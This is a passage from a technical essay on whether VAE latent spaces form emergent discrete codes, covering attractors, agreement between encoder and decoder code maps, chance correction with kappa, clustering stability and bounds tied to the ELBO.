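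- Standard starting weights often make a network shrink differences before training begins.
- Weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps the weights small.
- A narrow latent space limits how many directions of variation can survive a round.
- Training on noisy or partly hidden inputs teaches the network to ignore small changes.

The divergence term in a VAE's objective also pushes in this direction. None of these pressures is defined in terms of codes, so discrete basins could be fully emergent.

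The number of attractors also changes with training. Fumero and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on MNIST with 128 latent dimensions had a single attractor at first. The number then grew, and for latents that started from real images it levelled off at about the same time as the test error. This resembles the symbolic reading of Hayashi's long run, in which a vocabulary appears gradually.

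Hayashi connects attractors with the "metastable codes" described earlier, which are regions that a random walk through the latent space takes a long time to leave. One version of the walk uses the encoder's blots, and another uses the exact posteriors that follow from the decoder. If both walks come close to deterministic maps that shrink distances within a cell by a factor of at least $\lambda$, and the two maps never differ there by more than $\varepsilon$, their attractors lie within

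$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}$$

of each other. Here $\lambda$ is the share of a distance that remains after one step. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the attractors are at most 0.2 apart, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ they could be a full unit apart. The result concerns only the attractors. Hayashi notes that the basins can still have different borders, and that a map which shrinks distances everywhere has just one attractor, which is collapse rather than a vocabulary.

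Attractors need not correspond to kinds, either. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on small images, with between 2 and 512 latent dimensions. In those with 2 to 16 dimensions, the decoded attractors tended to resemble particular training images, and the networks reconstructed new images less well. Attractors like these are discrete, but they represent individual images rather than kinds. An autoencoder that returned every latent exactly to its starting point would have no attractors, however well it worked.

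Attractors in larger models also contain information about what the network has learned. Fumero and colleagues computed 4,096 attractors from random noise for the autoencoder used in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mixtures of a few of these attractors reconstructed images from six datasets better than mixtures of random directions did. But the reconstructions combined several attractors in adjustable amounts, so the attractors are more like ingredients than like words, which a speaker chooses one at a time.

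The network may not use its basins, however. An ordinary VAE decodes a latent only once, so in the example above, the decoder receives 0.1 and draws the output for 0.1, not the output for 0.96. Basins are still a good candidate for units that belong to the model, but their existence does not show that the model treats all the latents in a basin alike in normal use.

### Evidence from use in language models

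Recent work directly tests use in language models. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns of arbitrary words. For example, given "fig lamp fig", "rope moon rope" and then "salt door", the model should answer "salt", because the third word repeats the first. Under the other rule, the third word repeats the second. The model was right 95% of the time after two examples.

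Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three stages, each using different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers convert words into abstract variables, such as "the first item". Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next. Heads in the later layers look up the word that the predicted variable currently stands for.

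They tested this by copying internal activity from a second prompt into the original. Suppose the second prompt is "lamp fig fig", "moon rope rope", "door salt". The correct answer is again "salt", but this time because the third word repeats the second. If the copied activity represents particular words, the answer to the original prompt should stay "salt". If it represents the variable "second item", the answer should change to "door", which is wrong for both prompts. For a fairly small set of heads, copying the activity shifted the model's preference towards the answer expected if the activity represents the variable.

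Yang and colleagues also disabled heads, starting with those that had the strongest effects. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the least relevant heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. Together, the experiments show that the model depends on these heads and that changing their content changes the answer in the predicted way.

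This is a different kind of evidence from agreement between two code maps, which researchers measure without changing the network. Yang and colleagues changed the network's internal state and predicted an answer that neither prompt would normally produce. The variables also kept their roles when the words changed, which is much closer to combinatorial accounts of symbols than giving each latent one label. The researchers had to propose the variables themselves, but their predictions about the model could have been wrong.

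Yang and colleagues do not claim that the model is a perfect symbol system. The outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words, so the variables were not fully abstract. They also point out that the architecture may help, because attention compares items and keeps the information used to find an item separate from the information retrieved. The mechanism is emergent in that nobody trained the model to use variables, though the architecture may have made them easier to learn.

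These findings make the symbolic reading of VAEs more plausible in general, because they show that training can produce symbol-like mechanisms that nobody specified. But they are only weak evidence that any particular VAE has such mechanisms. Llama3-70B learned from text, which is already made of symbols, and its task required it to apply a rule to new words. Reconstructing images doesn't require a VAE to use variables in a comparable way.

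### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that the discrete units belong to the model. We can confirm from the objective that training does not require matching codes. When agreement is high and many codes are in use, we can also be fairly confident that the decoder responds to the encoder's distinctions, at least in the limited sense that its outputs fall on the same sides of the borders. And if there were shared discrete units that could have been arranged differently, it would be reasonable to call them a convention.

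High agreement does not show that such units exist, since agreement can be just as high in a smooth latent space. Evidence on that question comes from other observations, such as clusters found without fixing their number, basins that the network's own behaviour determines, and outputs that stay the same within a cell and change at its border. With that evidence, a defender can use agreement to argue that the encoder and decoder share the units. Without it, the 98% agreement could come from two partitions that divide a smooth space in nearly the same places, and the next step is to look for other causes of the alignment.

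## How high agreement arises without symbols

Two maps can match closely for reasons unrelated to symbols. At least six such reasons could explain a result like Hayashi's, and each has testable consequences. Some tests need only the joint code table, while others require training another network.

### Collapse

In the simplest case, the encoder and decoder both end up using a single code, so agreement is 1 and the effective code rate is zero.

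In "Agreement is not emergence", Hayashi concludes from this case that agreement is "a disagreement probe, not a stand-alone representation-quality metric". Low agreement reveals a mismatch, but high agreement needs support from other measurements. Hayashi recommends checking how evenly the model uses its codes, how much information the codes carry about the input, the rate, and how strongly the decoder's output depends on the latent.

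Collapse produces high agreement without symbols only when the encoder's and decoder's maps both assign most latents to the same code. In five of the twelve models in Hayashi's October replication, only one encoder code held more than 1% of the draws, but agreement ranged from just 2% to 33% because the decoder's map gave most of the same latents other labels.

Counting the codes in use is a poor check for collapse, because a nearly collapsed model can still use every code. Suppose one of ten codes holds 91% of the latents on both maps and the other nine hold 1% each. All ten codes are in use, but the two labels would match on about 83% of latents even if they were independent.

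### Chance

High agreement can also arise with two codes. Suppose each map gives code 1 to 95% of latents and code 2 to the other 5%, and the two labels are independent. Both labels are 1 with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and both are 2 with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Agreement is therefore 90.5%, although neither label helps to predict the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 for measuring how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. If $A_0$ is the agreement that independent labels with the same frequencies would have, then

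$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

Kappa is 1 when the labels always match and 0 when they match only as often as independent labels would. In the table of 1,000 draws, agreement was 0.93, well above the roughly 0.34 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.59/0.66, or about 0.89.

Chance can explain much more of the agreement in one result than in another with the same headline figure. With ten equally common codes, 95% agreement gives a kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.94. With two codes that each map assigns to 95% and 5% of latents, the same agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. Out of 1,000 latents, 925 would get code 1 from both maps, 25 would get code 2 from both, and 50 would get different codes. Only half of the latents that the encoder's map puts in the rarer code would get the same code from the decoder's map.

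We can estimate kappa for Hayashi's breast cancer models from the average entropies in the May paper. These imply that about 60% of the encoder's labels and 66% of the decoder's were the larger code. Chance agreement would then be about 53%, and the reported 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83, which is well above chance but less impressive than the raw percentage.

The effective code rate also detects chance agreement, since it is zero for independent labels. Kappa's advantage is that its scale is similar to that of agreement, but it is undefined (0/0) when the model has fully collapsed. More seriously, kappa corrects only for the agreement expected from independent labels. Two maps of the same space are rarely independent, so a high kappa is still consistent with several explanations.

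### Codes that the designer built in

Hayashi also measured agreement in a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a built-in codebook. The model had ten codebook entries and was trained on 15,000 MNIST images. The two labels matched on all 10,000 test images. All ten codes were used, with shares from 1.0% to 31.9%, so neither collapse nor chance can explain the score.

The way a VQ-VAE works can produce high agreement without symbols. The encoder's label is the number of the nearest codebook entry, say entry 7. The network then replaces the latent with entry 7, and the decoder produces an image from it. The decoder's label is the number of the prototype most like that image, and prototype 7 is the image decoded from entry 7. The two images are identical, so their divergence is zero and the decoder's label is also 7. The labels can differ only if two entries decode to the same image.

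This argument doesn't depend on training. A VQ-VAE with random weights would also score 10,000 out of 10,000, as long as its ten entries decoded to ten different images. Hayashi presents the result as the limiting case of the framework, in which agreement is 1 by construction, and as a check that the decoder keeps its ten outputs distinct. The result is a good check of that, but it can't be evidence that discreteness emerged.

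Designers can also build in discreteness less visibly, through the training targets. In one of Hayashi's side experiments, the targets were the ten class labels of CIFAR-10, and agreement reached 95% within 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 196,200 in the long training run on synthetic data. Hayashi changed several other settings too, so the labels may not be the main reason for the speed. But training a decoder to output one of ten labels encourages it to divide its latent space into ten parts. Before calling discreteness emergent, a researcher should therefore check whether it came from the architecture, the prior or the training targets.

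### Shared reference points

An ordinary VAE has no codebook, so the decoder's prototypes are taken from the encoder's cluster centres. The decoder's map therefore always assigns code 3 to the centre of cluster 3. The encoder's map usually does the same, though it can assign that centre to a neighbouring component that is much heavier or narrower. As a result, the two maps tend to match at all K centres regardless of what the network has learned.

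How far this match extends depends on the decoder. Suppose latents are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the encoder's map divides the line into ten equal cells, and the decoder's output is a single number that always rises from left to right. Between neighbouring centres, the output rises from one prototype to the next, so the decoder's border lies somewhere between those centres, while the encoder's border is halfway between them. The two borders are therefore less than half a cell apart, and across all nine pairs of borders, the partitions disagree on less than 45% of the latents. Any such decoder, trained or not, will have more than 55% agreement with the encoder, compared with 10% for independent labels.

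To find out how much the shared centres contribute to agreement, we can fit the decoder's prototypes to its own outputs instead. In the earlier example, the decoder draws corners whose sharpness is the square of the latent's position. With two codes and shared centres, the decoder's border was at 0.56 and agreement was 94%. If we instead cluster the decoded drawings into two groups by sharpness, the border moves to 0.64. The encoder's border is still at 0.5, so agreement drops to 86%, even though the decoder has not changed. A separately fitted map has its own numbering, so we must also pair the labels in whichever way gives the most matches.

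Hayashi notes the link between the maps when describing the control in which the encoder's mixture was refitted to draws. The prototypes changed with the mixture, so "one analyst choice moves both readers". In one SVHN model, this refit raised agreement from 2% to 30% without changing the network.

The same model had shared centres when agreement was 2%, so shared centres do not guarantee high agreement. The late rise in agreement during the long training run is better evidence of their limits, because the maps shared their centres both before and after it. Shared centres could matter more in a model whose decoder is smoother from the start.

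### A smooth continuum

A VAE can pass all the checks so far and still have no discrete units. In one constructed example, the latents are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the decoder copies its input, so $d(z)=z$.

1. We divide the line into ten equal bins, with centres at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The encoder's borders are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
2. Decoding the centres gives the prototypes. Because the decoder copies its input, the prototypes are also 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.
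3. We label each latent by the prototype nearest to its output. The label changes halfway between neighbouring prototypes, which is again at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
4. The two maps are identical, so agreement is 1. Each code holds 10% of the latents, kappa is 1, and the effective code rate is log 10, or 2.30 nats, the most that ten codes can have.

The agreement score is perfect even though the latents have no clusters and the decoder's output changes at the same rate everywhere. We would have got the same score with seven bins or 23.

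The result doesn't depend on the decoder copying its input exactly. Let the output be $d(z)=z^2$, with the same ten bins. The prototypes on either side of an encoder border $b$ are now $(b-0.05)^2$ and $(b+0.05)^2$. The decoder's label changes where the output is halfway between them, at the latent

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{(b-0.05)^2+(b+0.05)^2}{2}}=\sqrt{b^2+0.0025}.$$

The border at 0.1 moves to 0.1118, the one at 0.5 to 0.5025, and the one at 0.9 to 0.9014. The nine shifts total 0.0345, so agreement is about 0.965. Kappa is 0.96, and the code rate is 94% of its maximum. With 100 bins, agreement would rise to about 0.994, because the curve is nearly straight across such narrow bins.

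The example extends to any number of dimensions. Suppose the encoder's map assigns each latent to its nearest centre, and the decoder preserves distances up to a common scale, so that latents twice as far apart produce outputs twice as far apart. The nearest centre then always has the nearest prototype, and agreement is exactly 1 however the latents are distributed. For a smooth decoder, agreement largely measures whether latents that are close together by the encoder's measure also produce similar outputs, which is useful in a VAE but has little to do with symbols.

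Probabilistic principal component analysis is a fitted model that comes close to this example. Its average output is a linear function of the latent, so it can't stay steady within a cell and jump at the border. Yet in Hayashi's versions with two latent dimensions, two of the three pairs of maps disagreed on only 3.3% to 4.9% of latents drawn from encoded data, which may itself have clusters. The prior is a single Gaussian, so latents drawn from it can't have clusters, but in the ten-dimensional version the maps still agreed on 45% to 77% of them.

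To distinguish a continuum from discrete units, we need to look at the space between the cells, for example by comparing the density of latents at a border with the density at the two neighbouring centres. If two equally common Gaussian clusters have standard deviation 1 and centres four units apart, the density at the border is about 27% of the density at the centres. On the evenly filled line, it is 100%. If k-means splits a single Gaussian into two halves, the figure is about 138%, because the border runs through the densest part of the space.

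Three precautions make this test more reliable. The densities should be estimated from the latents rather than from the fitted mixture, which has bumps even where the latents have none. The test should use latents that were not used to fit the map, since a clustering algorithm can place borders in accidental gaps in a small sample. It should also cover posterior draws as well as posterior means, because broad posteriors can fill a gap that is clear at the means. Densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions, but we can project the latents onto the line between two centres and count how many fall near the border.

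### The wrong number of codes

No single value of K stood out for its agreement on Hayashi's four small datasets. The table shows agreement at the encoder means, averaged over five seeds, with the maps refitted for each K without class labels.

| Dataset | Known classes | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 10 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.853 | 0.877 | 0.872 |
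| Wine | 3 | 0.969 | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.932 | 0.911 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.939 | 0.929 | 0.919 | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| Two moons | 2 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.988 |

On two moons, the correct K has the highest agreement, but only by a small margin. Six codes gave 98.8% agreement, so someone who saw only that result might have concluded that there were six symbols, although the dataset has two crescents. The smooth line suggests why agreement can be high for the wrong K. Only one latent dimension was active in these models, so the encoder means lay roughly along a line, which can be cut into any number of pieces. If the decoder's output changes fairly steadily along that line, agreement will be high for every K.

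Agreement is also highest at the correct K on breast cancer, but chance could explain that. If the codes were equally common, the partitions would match by chance half the time with two codes and a third of the time with three. Correcting for this would give a kappa of 0.88 for K = 2 and 0.89 for K = 3, so two codes would no longer have an advantage. On wine, agreement was lowest at the correct K, though it varied so much between seeds that the order means little. The sweep on digits stopped well short of ten codes. The main audit used ten, and agreement was 0.746, lower than for any K in the sweep.

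On the synthetic data with ten planted clusters, agreement declines beyond K = 10. This is evidence against a smooth continuum, where finer bins would tend to raise agreement, as they did with the squared decoder. The decline makes sense if the decoder produces nearly the same output throughout a cluster, because splitting that cluster in two then gives two almost identical prototypes, and tiny differences decide which one is nearer.

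However, the sweep used one trained model and started at K = 8, so we can't tell whether agreement peaks near ten codes or would have been higher with four or five. The sweep also didn't distinguish eight codes from ten. A more informative sweep would run from two codes to well past the suspected number, correct for chance at each step, and cover several trained models.

There may also be more than one correct K. *Reproducible k-means clustering in galaxy feature data from the GAMA survey* (2018) points out that true clusters can form a hierarchy, with several good values of K. In a VAE trained on digits, for example, sevens with and without a crossbar could form two clusters inside a larger one.

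### Borders that are stable but arbitrary

Statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades. One popular way of choosing K is to cluster several samples of the same data and see whether the results match. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the theory behind this method. If $C_K(S)$ and $C_K(S')$ are the clusterings of two samples of $n$ points, the instability for K clusters is

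$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(C_K(S),\,C_K(S')\big)\big].$$

Here $d$ is the share of points whose labels differ, after pairing the labels in the way that gives the most matches. The correct K should give the most stable result. Suppose the data form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. Only K = 4 gives the same answer every time. With K = 2, one sample may give a vertical split and another a horizontal one. With K = 5, the algorithm must cut one of the four clusters in half, and which one may vary.

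*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) shows that a clustering can be stable even when the number of clusters, K, is wrong. Its theorem concerns an idealised k-means algorithm that always finds the best possible centres. If the underlying distribution has a single best set of K centres, instability falls to zero as the samples grow, because large samples resemble the distribution they came from and so their best centres converge on the same places. For example, if the data form three clusters and two of them are close together, K = 2 reliably groups those two. The result stays unstable only if several solutions tie for best, usually because of symmetry.

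Points spread evenly along a line have a single best division into ten bins, so two large samples would give almost the same borders, even though the points form no clusters. This example therefore passes a test of reproducibility as well as the agreement test. Agreement between partitions can be reproducible and still reflect only the shape of the distribution and the rule for dividing it.

Stability can still be useful despite the theorem, which von Luxburg regards as mostly an artefact of the idealised setting. In practice, k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in a local optimum. With two well-separated clusters and K = 3, it may split the left cluster on one run and the right cluster on the next, and this instability shows that K is too large. Von Luxburg and colleagues (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, argue that this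 is why the most stable K is often the true one, if the clusters are well separated and the starting centres are suitably chosen.

Agreement can't detect this kind of instability, because the decoder's prototypes follow the encoder's centres. Whether a fit splits the left cluster or the right one, both maps split the same cluster. An extreme case is a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud divided in half, where a line through the centre is equally good at any angle. With a decoder that preserves distances, agreement is 100% at every angle. But two encoder maps with lines at random angles match on only 75% of latents on average, even with the best pairing of their labels.

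A researcher should refit the encoder's map several times, from different samples and starting points, and compare the resulting maps. If they differ while agreement stays high within each fit, the borders come from the fitting, not the network. If they match, the borders may still be arbitrary, as the theorem shows. According to von Luxburg, high instability is a sign that borders run through crowded regions, but low instability doesn't guarantee that they run through empty ones. Von Luxburg considers the known counterexamples rather artificial. The density test is still more direct, because it tests for the gaps themselves.

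### Baselines without structure

Another approach is to measure how much agreement the same procedure finds on data with no structure to discover. Von Luxburg describes several such baselines for clustering. They are needed because instability tends to increase with K, the number of clusters requested, even when the data has none, so the raw score is biased towards small values of K.

The simplest baseline randomly shuffles one set of labels among the points. For code maps, the average agreement after shuffling equals the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, so this baseline tests only whether the two sets of labels are related at all.

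A stronger baseline keeps the procedure but removes the clusters. Von Luxburg mentions sampling evenly from the region that the data occupy, or shuffling each dimension of the data separately. For a VAE, we could shuffle each latent dimension separately, refit both maps, and measure agreement with the original decoder. Shuffling can fail when clusters line up with the axes. For example, if four clusters sit at the corners of an axis-aligned square, shuffling produces the same four clusters. Sampling from a single Gaussian with the latents' mean and covariance avoids this problem. With either method, the decoder may receive latents unlike those it trained on, which could lower agreement for reasons unrelated to the clusters.

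A more convincing test would be to train a second VAE on data that have no kinds, such as the drawings that change evenly from a circle to a square, using the same architecture, K and method of fitting maps. If the second VAE also reaches 95% agreement, the original's 95% agreement gives no reason to prefer discrete units over a continuum.

Measuring agreement in an untrained network would show how much of it comes from the architecture and the shared centres. Hayashi reports no such measurement, but agreement was low early in the long training run, which suggests that training accounted for most of that run's final agreement.

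Recent work on sparse autoencoders shows how misleading a score can be without such baselines. A sparse autoencoder approximates each of a language model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set, and researchers hope that each direction represents a concept the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores show that the directions are the right ones.

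The first test used artificial vectors made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of sparse autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation in the vectors. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore did not show that a sparse autoencoder had found the directions used to make the data.

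With real language models, nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that were partly random. One version kept its directions fixed at random values. Another kept the rules for activating them fixed. A third let the directions move during training, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. The headline comparison between the baselines and fully trained sparse autoencoders was close on all four measures:

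| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the directions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one direction | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version that did best overall was only partly random. Its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62, so training matters. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They also cite a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues whose title describes a related problem, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

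Researchers could run similar baselines for agreement by freezing a VAE's decoder at random weights and training only the encoder, and then doing the reverse. If the version with a random decoder reached 85% and the ordinary VAE reached 95%, training the decoder would account for only the last ten points. Even a large gap would not show that the units are discrete, since training can also produce a smooth decoder that preserves distances well. Only the comparison with a VAE trained on data without kinds bears directly on whether the units are discrete.

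## What the training report and the bounds can establish

People who train VAEs usually log the reconstruction term, the rate, the ELBO and a histogram of how often each code occurs. These figures don't determine how well the encoder and decoder partitions agree, even when the model reconstructs every input perfectly. Agreement has to be measured separately, by mapping both partitions and looking up thousands of latents on each map. The variational gap and the rate limit how much the measured agreement can change when the latents come from a different distribution, but these limits are often too loose to be useful.

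### Equal statistics, opposite agreement

Suppose two VAEs each use three codes equally often. In the first, the decoder's map always gives the same code as the encoder's. In the second, the decoder's map gives code 2 when the encoder's gives code 1, code 3 when it gives code 2, and code 1 when it gives code 3.

| Encoder code | First VAE: share with decoder code 1, 2, 3 | Second VAE: share with decoder code 1, 2, 3 |
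|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 0 | 0, 1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1/3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 0 |

Every row and column adds up to 1/3, so all the code histograms are the same, with an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats. The effective code rate is also log 3 in both VAEs, because each of the three filled cells holds 1/3 of the latents, compared with 1/9 if the codes were independent, and so contributes (1/3) log 3. Yet agreement is 1 in the first VAE and 0 in the second. Hayashi proved in May that such a pair exists for every K of two or more.

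So statistics about code use cannot show whether the encoder and decoder partitions agree. Zero agreement also does not rule out emergent symbols, because the two maps in the second VAE have the same vocabulary, numbered differently.

These statistics also miss differences that are not due to renumbering. In October, Hayashi gave two tables in which codes 1, 2 and 3 hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the latents on both maps, and the code rate is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Agreement is 91.7% in one table. In the other it is zero, because every latent with encoder code 1 gets decoder code 2 or 3, and every latent with encoder code 2 or 3 gets decoder code 1. No renumbering turns one table into the other. In the second table, the decoder's map merges two of the encoder's codes and splits the third.

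Histograms are more informative about agreement when one code dominates. If code 1 holds 95% of the latents on both maps, 5% lie outside it on each map, so at least 90% must have code 1 on both. In general, if both maps have the same histogram and the largest code has share $m$, agreement is at least $2m-1$. Hayashi argued in May that uneven code use would not narrow the range of possible agreement, but that argument required the histograms to match only up to renumbering of the codes. The October result requires them to match code by code and gives the correct limit. This guaranteed agreement is little evidence of symbols, because it comes from one code holding nearly all the latents.

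Even together, agreement and the code rate don't show which codes are confused with each other. Two further tables from Hayashi both have 70% agreement, equally common codes and a code rate of 0.49 nats. In one, each code's errors all go to the next code, and the last code's errors go to the first. In the other, about four fifths of the errors are swaps between codes 1 and 3, which would be a reason to suspect that the researcher has cut one region in two. Only the full joint code table distinguishes these cases.

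### Pairing the labels

If the numbers on the two maps are arbitrary, the obvious remedy is to pair the codes in whichever way gives the most matches and then count:

$$A_{\text{matched}}=\max_{\pi}\sum_i P(i,\pi(i)).$$

Here $\pi$ assigns each encoder code a different decoder code. With ten codes there are about 3.6 million pairings. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows roughly as $K^3$.

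If the decoder's codes in the earlier table of 1,000 draws had been numbered one ahead, the diagonal would hold 5, 20 and 10 draws, and raw agreement would be 3.5% instead of 93%. The six possible pairings of encoder and decoder codes would give 35, 35, 285, 315, 400 and 930 matches, and the best one recovers the 93%.

People who evaluate clusterings routinely pair clusters with classes before measuring accuracy. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) warns against using ordinary accuracy for clusters, because cluster numbers are defined only up to a permutation. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) applies k-means to a generative model's latent means, pairs the clusters with the true classes by the Hungarian algorithm, and cross-checks the result with two scores that need no pairing. Pairing is clearly right here, since nothing links cluster 4 to class 4 in advance.

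Whether to match labels before comparing two code maps depends on the purpose. A program that writes code 3 and gets code 1 back will fail, and a matched score of 100% would hide the failure. Hayashi therefore recommends reporting both the raw and the matched score when the labels are arbitrary. The matched score is fairer for judging whether symbols have emerged. The two scores may differ little in Hayashi's usual construction, because the decoder's map takes its numbering from the encoder's cluster centres, which makes a wholesale renumbering unlikely.

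However, matching always inflates the result. With K codes, the share of matches averages exactly 1/K over all pairings, so the best pairing scores at least 1/K, or 50% when there are two codes.

Pairing the labels inflates agreement most when one code dominates. In *Truecluster matching*, Oehlschlägel (2007) imagined an algorithm that divides 100 cases into 99 normal ones and one outlier chosen at random. After the best pairing of labels, two runs agree on about 98% of the cases on average, though Cohen's kappa is zero. Oehlschlägel also doubted that chance corrections such as kappa go far enough, because nearby points tend to end up in the same cluster even when the data have no clusters. The evenly filled line from the previous section is an extreme case, with a kappa of 1 and no clusters. *Comparing partitions through the Matching Error* (2019) derives a formal test of whether two partitions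 are independent after pairing, but two maps of a smooth space would look dependent for the same reason.

Fränti (2026) points out in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that large codes can also hide disagreement on small ones. Suppose both maps assign the same 91% of the latents to one code and divide the rest equally among nine others, but the latents in each of those nine codes on one map are spread evenly over all nine on the other. The matched score is still 92%. Fränti describes an alternative that divides the overlap of each pair by the size of the larger cluster and averages over the pairs, so that every code counts equally. This gives 20%, which much better describes a model with one working code out of ten.

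It also matters that no two encoder codes are paired with the same decoder code. If we matched each encoder code to its most common decoder code, a decoder map that put everything in code 1 would score 100%. With one-to-one pairing and three equally common encoder codes, the same map would score 33%.

### Two VAEs with identical reports

So far we have compared only tables, so some other part of the training report might still reveal the mismatch. Reconstruction is the natural candidate because it depends on the encoder and decoder working together. The central theorem of Hayashi's October paper rules this out by constructing two VAEs that differ in agreement but match on everything people normally log. The construction works as follows with three codes.

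1. The latent space is a square, and the prior is uniform over it. A three-by-three grid divides the square into nine equal cells. The encoder's map labels a latent by its row, and the decoder's map labels it by its column.
2. The data are three drawings, a circle, a triangle and a square, each equally common. There are also six junk drawings that never occur in the data.
3. In the first VAE, the encoder spreads the circle's latents evenly over the cell in row 1, column 1. The triangle gets row 2, column 2, and the square gets row 3, column 3. The decoder produces the right drawing everywhere in each of these cells, and a different junk drawing in each of the other six.
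4. In the second VAE, the circle gets row 1, column 2, the triangle gets row 2, column 3, and the square gets row 3, column 1. The decoder again produces the right drawing in these three cells and the six junk drawings in the rest.

Both VAEs reconstruct every drawing perfectly, so the ELBO is the negative of the rate. The rate is the divergence of the encoder's distribution, which covers one cell, from the prior, which covers nine. That is log 9, or 2.20 nats, so the ELBO is −2.20. Only one cell produces a circle, and its prior probability is 1/9, so the model's log-probability for a circle is also −2.20. The variational gap is therefore zero, and the encoder's distribution is the exact posterior.

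| Quantity | First VAE | Second VAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reconstruction term for each drawing | 0 | 0 |
| Rate for each drawing (nats) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| ELBO for each drawing | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Variational gap | 0 | 0 |
| Information latents carry about the input (nats) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Share of each code, on either map | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Effective code rate (nats) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Agreement after the best pairing | 1 | 1 |
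| Agreement under the prior | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agreement on encoded data | 1 | 0 |

The generated drawings don't help distinguish the models either, since both produce the same nine drawings equally often. Two thirds of the drawings are junk, so neither model is a good generator. The match requires this junk, because if the models generated only the data and inference was exact, the aggregate posterior would equal the prior, and agreement under the prior would reveal the answer.

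The average latents for the drawings, which aren't usually reported, do distinguish this pair. In the first VAE but not the second, the averages for the three drawings lie along the diagonal of the square, so their two coordinates rise together. Hayashi removes this difference with a four-dimensional version, in which the decoder's codes are interleaved sectors around a circle, like the alternating colours on a dartboard. Each code's sectors balance around the centre, so the average latent for every drawing is the same in both models. A researcher could then find a difference only by averaging products of several coordinates, and the construction can make the number of coordinates needed as large as one likes.

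The theorem is correct, but the way it fixes the maps limits its relevance to symbols. The decoder in the second VAE makes no mistakes and draws a circle wherever the encoder puts one. The disagreement comes entirely from labelling latents by column, regardless of what the decoder draws. If we built the decoder's map in the usual way, by decoding the centre of each occupied cell and labelling latents by the nearest prototype, agreement would be 1 in both VAEs. Hayashi states that the theorem assumes fixed maps and does not cover maps refitted to each model.

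A related result concerns rearranging a trained VAE's latent space in a way that leaves the prior unchanged, such as rotating it about the centre of a round Gaussian. If the encoder and decoder both follow the rearrangement, every reconstruction, rate and ELBO stays the same. But if the two code maps stay fixed, the latents may move from regions where the maps agree to regions where they don't. This is a risk for software that keeps an old lookup table after someone changes the model. For a researcher who fits new maps to each model, the result is mainly a reason to log the joint code table instead of inferring agreement from the ELBO.

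### How far a measured agreement can move

Once someone has measured agreement, the training objective becomes more useful. Suppose we measured 90% on draws from the encoder's distributions. We might want to know what we would have found with exact posteriors, which the encoder only approximates, or with latents from the prior, which the model uses for generation. Hayashi bounds both changes with the binary divergence, which is the Bernoulli divergence from the decoder's map, applied here to two agreement figures instead of two pixels:

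$$d(a\,\|\,b)=a\,\big[\log a-\log b\big]+(1-a)\,\big[\log(1-a)-\log(1-b)\big].$$

It is zero when $a=b$ and grows as they move apart. Write $A_q$ for agreement on encoded data, $A_{\text{exact}}$ for agreement under exact inference and $A_{\text{prior}}$ for agreement under the prior. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average variational gap and $\bar R$ is the rate, then

$$d(A_q\,\|\,A_{\text{exact}})\le\bar\Delta,\qquad d(A_q\,\|\,A_{\text{prior}})\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p)\le\bar R .$$

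Here $\bar q$ is the aggregate posterior and $p$ is the prior. Both bounds hold because discarding detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The variational gap is the average divergence of the encoder's distribution from the exact posterior. If we record only whether the two maps match at each latent, this divergence can't increase. The same argument, applied to the aggregate posterior and the prior, gives the other bound.

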